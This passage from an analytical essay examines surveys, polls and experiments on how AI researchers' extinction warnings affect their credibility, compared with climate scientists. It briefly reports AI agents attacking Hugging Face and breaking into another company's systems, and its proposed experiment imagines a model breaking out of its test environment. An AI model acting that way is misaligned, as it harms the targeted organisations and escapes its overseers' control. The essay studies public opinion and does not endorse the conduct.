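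The assumption matters when people report the results. A researcher might think there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will ever build such a machine, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if they do. Her overall estimate of disaster from that machine is 5 percent, but she will answer 10 percent if she has to assume the machine exists. This affects another result Felton reports, that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of "extremely bad" effects from human-level machines. It matters less for the question about extinction or disempowerment, which covered future AI advances in general. Dietterich's broader point about careful analysis applies to both questions.

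Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply. If researchers who put the risk at about 10 percent or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest, their true share would be about 26 to 35 percent, not 41 to 51. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers think extinction is a concern. Some critics also distrusted AI Impacts because it had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly emphasized AI's existential risks.

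A team at University College London avoided leading questions by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports these shares, among others:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
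| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype about AI | 5.1% |
| Keeping AI aligned with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam concludes that researchers are not much concerned about extinction, but the survey does not quite show that because respondents were asked only for their greatest worry. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud that is happening now. Those who feared losing control of AI also gave answers in more than one category. The last three rows of the table add up to 8.4 percent, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories. The survey better supports the claim that extinction does not dominate researchers' thinking. Karanam does not report a response rate.

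Tech Brew (2025) quotes a report, apparently from the same survey, that criticized "the loud voices of a few powerful people" for drowning out a wide range of views among researchers. The report blamed AI evangelists, company leaders and self-proclaimed experts.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Asked whether an AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4 percent found it very plausible, 33.3 percent somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent not at all plausible. A person can find something plausible and still think it unlikely, so these answers do not mean that two-thirds of respondents expect a disaster. Almost half expected AI's long-term effect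 on humanity to be good.

According to Alliancy's French report *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9 percent of the respondents considered malicious use the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2 percent chose effects on society such as concentrated power and economic disruption. Fewer chose AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

Almost 40 percent of the respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7 percent wanted to pause it, and a quarter preferred the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports, apparently from the same survey, that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A similar share of American adults, 55 percent, said in a September poll that a slowdown would be good (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say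 AI firms not doing enough*).

Cybernews surveyed only 103 people, so "more than half" is uncertain. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true share could be between about 45 and 65 percent. The response rate is unclear from the coverage. Cybernews also ran the survey only weeks after Coxon's resignation, when researchers with strong views on either side had more reason than usual to reply.

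## Does the climate evidence apply to AI researchers?

AI researchers who are thinking of signing a statement or testifying have little research on their own profession to guide them. Studies of climate scientists can help them only if the public reacts to both groups in much the same way. In one survey that compared the two directly, Americans viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists, but were much less politically divided about them. Warnings about AI and climate change also differ in who gives them, how much colleagues agree and what evidence supports them, so some climate findings should carry over better than others.

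### How Americans rate AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of a national panel of American adults, who were asked about climate scientists in November 2023 and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each survey had between 1,538 and 1,716 respondents, who rated 13 items from 1 to 5. The researchers group the items into five factors: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction and benefit.

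The table averages the published item scores, with each item under the factor that its subject suggests. A higher number means a better opinion.

| Factor | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.55 |
| Prudence | 3.05 | 2.61 | 2.84 |
| Lack of bias | 3.20 | 2.78 | 3.22 |
| Self-correction | 3.10 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
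| Benefit | 3.40 | 3.36 | 3.88 |

AI scientists came last on every factor, though they were almost level with climate scientists on self-correction and benefit. Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' poor overall rating mainly to one prudence item, the belief that their work has unintended consequences. AI scientists scored 2.33 on this item, the lowest score for any group on any item that year, while climate scientists scored 2.99. People did not see AI scientists as incompetent, rating their competence at 3.65.

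Unintended consequences cannot be the whole explanation. AI scientists trailed climate scientists by 0.66 points on the item about unintended consequences, but by almost as much on trustworthiness (0.65) and on sharing the respondent's values (0.64). Compared with scientists in general, they fell furthest behind on trustworthiness. Familiarity did not help much either. Between 2024 and 2025, AI scientists' score for benefiting the respondent personally rose from 3.15 to 3.34, while their trustworthiness score stayed at about 3. People may have found AI products more useful without thinking better of the people who make them.

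An AI researcher who warns that AI could get out of control is therefore telling people something many of them already suspect. The warning might make her seem more prudent than her colleagues. It might also remind people that her field created the danger. The survey cannot show which reaction is more common.

Politics mattered far less to opinions of AI scientists than to opinions of climate scientists:

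| | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, in points | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Variation in opinion explained by ideology | 31% | 17% | 2% |
| Variation explained by ideology and news sources together | 49% | 38% | 7% |

The researchers recorded people's news habits in March 2023, almost two years before they asked the last questions about AI. Some respondents must have changed their habits in between, which would make news sources seem less important than they were. But the same delay affected the 2025 figure for scientists in general, which was still 38 percent, so the delay explains little of the contrast.

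Dror Walter, who led the study reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, said that AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

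The findings about party and climate science should therefore apply less strongly to AI researchers for now. But conservatives turned against climate science partly because of what politicians said about it, and politicians have begun to take sides on AI. Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, while Donald Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction. In the experiment on Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden, Trump supporters who had not expected the journal to take sides lost the most trust in it. If people react to individuals in the same way, AI researchers might lose more trust than climate scientists by appearing with one party's politicians, because fewer people expect it of them.

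### Warnings from inside the companies

Climate scientists who campaign against oil seldom work for oil companies, but many of the people who warn about AI work for the companies that build it, and some run those companies or own shares in them. An audience can take their warnings as candour, since they are speaking against their own product, or as promotion. In the experiment with the fictional Dr Wilson, of the motives readers saw in him, wanting to serve the public was the most closely linked to his credibility. If AI audiences judge in the same way, the speakers' credibility depends largely on whether their warnings are taken as candour or promotion.

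Critics already suspect a commercial motive for the warnings. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) says that describing AI as dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which appeals to investors but frightens customers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that the warnings caused the investment boom. It suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and faster development then increased concern about extinction. But an audience may suspect a commercial motive even if the warnings do not attract investment.

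The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults that asked directly about motive. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26 percent called the warnings marketing. But a person can think that a chief executive sincerely fears his product and still think he is reckless to sell it. The question was about leaders, so it shows little about how people judge a university professor or an employee who has resigned.

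Leaving a company doesn't entirely remove the suspicion. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he stressed that his warning was not a marketing ploy, but some commentators were unconvinced, according to *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* on the Polish news site Interia.

The closest climate evidence may come from Shahzeen Attari and colleagues, who found that scientists lost credibility when people learned that they had large carbon footprints. A researcher who says AI might kill everyone and then goes back to work on it invites a similar but stronger charge of hypocrisy, because her job adds to the danger she describes. A professor who does not build frontier models is less open to that charge. If the same pattern holds for AI researchers, resigning should protect their credibility, but nobody has tested this.

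Distrust may also have different consequences in the two cases. Someone who distrusts climate scientists has a reason to doubt that warming is dangerous, and so to oppose rules to limit it, whereas someone who distrusts AI companies may want stricter rules for them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey analysis, found that support for AI regulation was higher among people who trusted government and lower among people who trusted the AI industry. A chief executive's warning might therefore lower his credibility and still increase support for regulating his company.

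### Disagreement among experts

Almost all the experiments on climate advocacy took place after climate scientists had agreed that people were warming the planet. The fictional scientists in these experiments added a recommendation to accepted facts. AI researchers who warn of extinction, by contrast, are making a claim that prominent colleagues reject. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, noted in 2023 that well-known figures' published estimates of the risk ranged from 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

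*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper suggests that the gap in knowledge affects how they assess the risk. If so, the disagreement might shrink as more researchers learn the arguments. But people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to study how to prevent one, which would produce the same pattern even if the arguments persuaded nobody.

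Signatures can make a field look more united than it is. *Why They're Worried* (2023) surveyed some of the earliest signatories of the letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months, and found a wide range of reasons for signing. Not all of those surveyed agreed with every line, and not every signature should be counted as support for the view that AI threatens human survival.

A journalist can easily find an eminent AI researcher on either side, so anyone who signs a warning should expect a reply from someone with similar credentials. The climate experiments left out such replies, so they are an especially poor guide here. AI researchers are in a position closer to Hansen's in 1988, when many colleagues thought he had gone beyond the evidence, than to that of climate scientists today. Unfortunately, nobody ran experiments on Hansen's audience, so his case is also the one with the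 least evidence about credibility.

### Forecasts and measurements

Other scientists could check Hansen's 1988 claim against temperature records, but a warning that AI will cause human extinction is a forecast about machines that do not exist yet. If the warning is right, nobody may be left to confirm it, and if nothing happens, people may conclude that the forecaster was wrong. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Even if the true figure were exactly 10 percent, there would be a 90 percent chance of no extinction in that decade. A decade without extinction would therefore be weak evidence about whether his estimate was reasonable, though opponents would probably still cite it against him.

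Climate projections have a similar weakness, which Patrick Michaels exploited in his attacks on Hansen. But a temperature projection gives a number for every year, so scientists could compare Hansen's scenarios with the temperature record as it accumulated. AI researchers have no such series for extinction, though they do have a growing record of incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which investigators could examine in detail. A researcher who testifies about those incidents is in much the same position as Hansen with his thermometer readings, so the climate evidence should apply better to her than to a colleague who gives a probability of extinction.

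### Requests and assessment bodies

In the earlier experiments, calls for nuclear power and compulsory flu shots lowered a scientist's credibility, while a call for solar rebates raised it. The 22-word statement that AI researchers signed in 2023 did not call for any policy, so this evidence suggests that signing it put their credibility at fairly little risk.

Many of the more specific requests should be safe too, because they are popular. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such rules also burden companies, whereas a compulsory flu shot affects everyone. Asking for a ban is riskier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favoured a pause and 31 percent wanted development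 to continue, so a researcher who demanded a pause would oppose nearly a third of her audience.

Being specific may even help with conservatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives accepted particular measures, such as a duty to report incidents, more readily than "more regulation". This conflicts with the idea that a scientist takes more risk as her request becomes more detailed, although the groups were judging messages, not scientists.

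Climate scientists can also point to the IPCC. People who doubt an individual advocate can check her claims against its reports, and a scientist who wants to stay neutral can contribute to them without campaigning. The closest counterpart in AI is the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI, which has had little time to build a comparable record. Until people know and trust its assessments, they are more likely to judge expert opinion by open letters, whose signatories choose themselves.

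A new panel also depends more on its members' reputations. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, has signed several of the warnings. IPCC authors may also recommend policies under their own names, but each is one of hundreds, and the IPCC's reputation does not depend on a few of them. Bengio's public warnings could therefore affect trust in the UN panel more than one climate scientist's advocacy affects trust in the IPCC.

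### How people respond to extinction warnings

Days after the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word sentence in 2023, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults. After adjusting the results to match the population, it estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26 percent disagreed. It also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, pulled up by a minority who gave very high numbers. The median was 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent.

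Agreeing with the sentence did not mean that people were worried. In the same poll, 68 percent worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects on their daily lives. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the sentence might not support specific policies either.

The organisation later asked a new sample to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) analyses the comments of the 31 percent who disagreed:

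| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough to do harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

None of these common reasons was about the signatories' motives or honesty. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and one said, "It's not nuclear war bad". The researchers wondered whether such comparisons might provoke a backlash. But people's stated reasons can be incomplete, and respondents were reacting only to a sentence. If they had heard Sam Altman read it aloud, they might have thought more about why he had signed it.

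In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, but came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. These rankings show which messages people found compelling, but people can agree with a message without acting on it.

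The researchers suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own experience. But they did not test these explanations separately, and nuclear war is also an abstract and deadly threat, yet it has moved the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that in the 1980s people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

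The researchers made people choose between messages, so their results show how the messages rank against each other. A message can come last and still persuade some people, and the test can't show that an extinction warning does any harm. The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone signed a petition. They work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, so they had a practical interest in finding the best message but no obvious reason to want the extinction warning to fail.

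A poll also suggests that people can believe a warning without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June 2026. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

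Engagious found that an account of a real event persuaded people more than warnings from famous people did. In July 2026 it told focus groups of liberals and conservatives that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August it instead told new groups about the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect, and many participants were horrified.

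The comparison had no control group, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. The result still fits the reasons people gave Rethink Priorities in 2023. Hearing about an attack gives someone who thinks AI is not yet a threat more reason to reconsider than hearing another opinion does. The result also suggests that conservatives may discount a warning because of who gives it, as they do with climate scientists. But all three men run companies, so the groups provide no evidence about independent researchers.

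Researchers can change minds in person, at least among people who come to listen. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. People who attend such a talk are also unusual. Their median estimate of the risk afterward was 70 percent, far above the 15 percent Rethink Priorities found in the general public with a somewhat different question.

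There is less reason to fear, as critics of the 2023 sentence did, that extinction warnings crowd out concern about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce that concern. The experiments measured concern about AI, not what readers thought of the people giving the warnings.

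### Polls taken during a crisis

By September 2026 most Americans told pollsters they saw some danger. In the Politico poll, 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent of both Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters thought it almost certain. The two groups differed more on policy, with 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters in favour of a pause.

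According to The Straits Times, 73 percent of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The same share thought that safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

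It is hard to tell how much of this concern came from researchers' warnings. The Politico poll ran from 13 to 15 September, soon after Coxon, Hubinger and others spoke out. Coxon had resigned days earlier, and Amodei had just called for a slower pace. But the public had also learned that summer that AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The incidents made the researchers' warnings newsworthy, and reporters quoted the researchers to explain the incidents, so most people heard about both together. The effect of Hansen's testimony is hard to judge for the same reason, because he spoke during a drought that might have drawn attention to the greenhouse effect without him.

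Comparing polls over time does not solve the problem. In early June, 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction was likely, and in September, 37 percent of all adults saw a significant or almost certain risk. These figures don't establish a rise in concern, because the polls covered different groups and the first question was about whether extinction was likely, while the second was about how large the risk was. Reuters/Ipsos did repeat a question, and the share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. Assuming the August poll was of similar size, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points and the difference has a margin of about 4, so the rise could be chance.

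Even a large and certain rise in public concern would not show how much researchers had contributed to it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Pollsters could compare them with the other respondents, but people who follow such news differ in education, politics and prior worry, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of the news. Public concern is also a poor measure of researchers' credibility, because people who become more afraid of AI may come to think less of the researchers who built it.

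### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether signing a warning or testifying changes an AI researcher's credibility. The existing studies tested the text of a statement, compared messages or measured fear of AI. Researchers could adapt the climate studies' method quite easily to test this.

Each participant would read about a fictional AI researcher, Dr Lee, who has investigated an incident in which a model broke out of its test environment. The incident would be the same in every version, so it could not cause differences in reaction. Some participants would read only Lee's findings. Others would also read that Lee had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, and the rest that Lee had urged a Senate committee to require licences for the most powerful models. Within each of these three groups, the experimenters would describe Lee to some participants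 as a university professor, to others as an employee of an AI company, and to the rest as someone who had just resigned from one, making nine groups in all.

The participants would then rate Lee's competence, honesty, good intentions and impartiality, the last of which the credibility scale in the climate experiments left out. They would also say whether they thought Lee wanted to protect the public or promote a company. They would rate AI researchers in general, to detect any spillover from their views of Lee, and say whether they supported licences. The experimenters should record each person's politics beforehand and repeat the questions a month later.

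The experiment would need about 7,200 people, in nine groups of 800. Two groups of about 390 people each are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations 80% of the time. But testing whether signing hurts a company employee 0.2 standard deviations more than it hurts a professor means comparing two differences, which takes about 780 people in each group. Even with 7,200 people, comparing the 2,400 who read about each kind of conduct would reveal a spillover of 0.06 standard deviations only a little more than half the time.

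To test directly whether the climate evidence applies to AI researchers, the experimenters could have three further groups of 800 read matching texts about a university climate scientist who reports findings, signs a statement or testifies. If it does apply, Professor Lee and the climate scientist should gain or lose about the same amount from the same conduct, provided their proposals are equally popular. If company employees lose much more than professors by signing, that would suggest audiences see a warning from inside a company as promotion. The results for employees who had resigned would show whether leaving removes that suspicion.

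Unlike the fictional Dr Lee, Geoffrey Hinton already has a reputation with many people. A second experiment could use real footage, showing some people part of Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony and others a clip of him explaining his research. Half of each group could then watch a reply from a scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, such as Yann LeCun. That would measure how much speaking out harms a scientist's credibility in a field where an eminent colleague is likely to disagree publicly.
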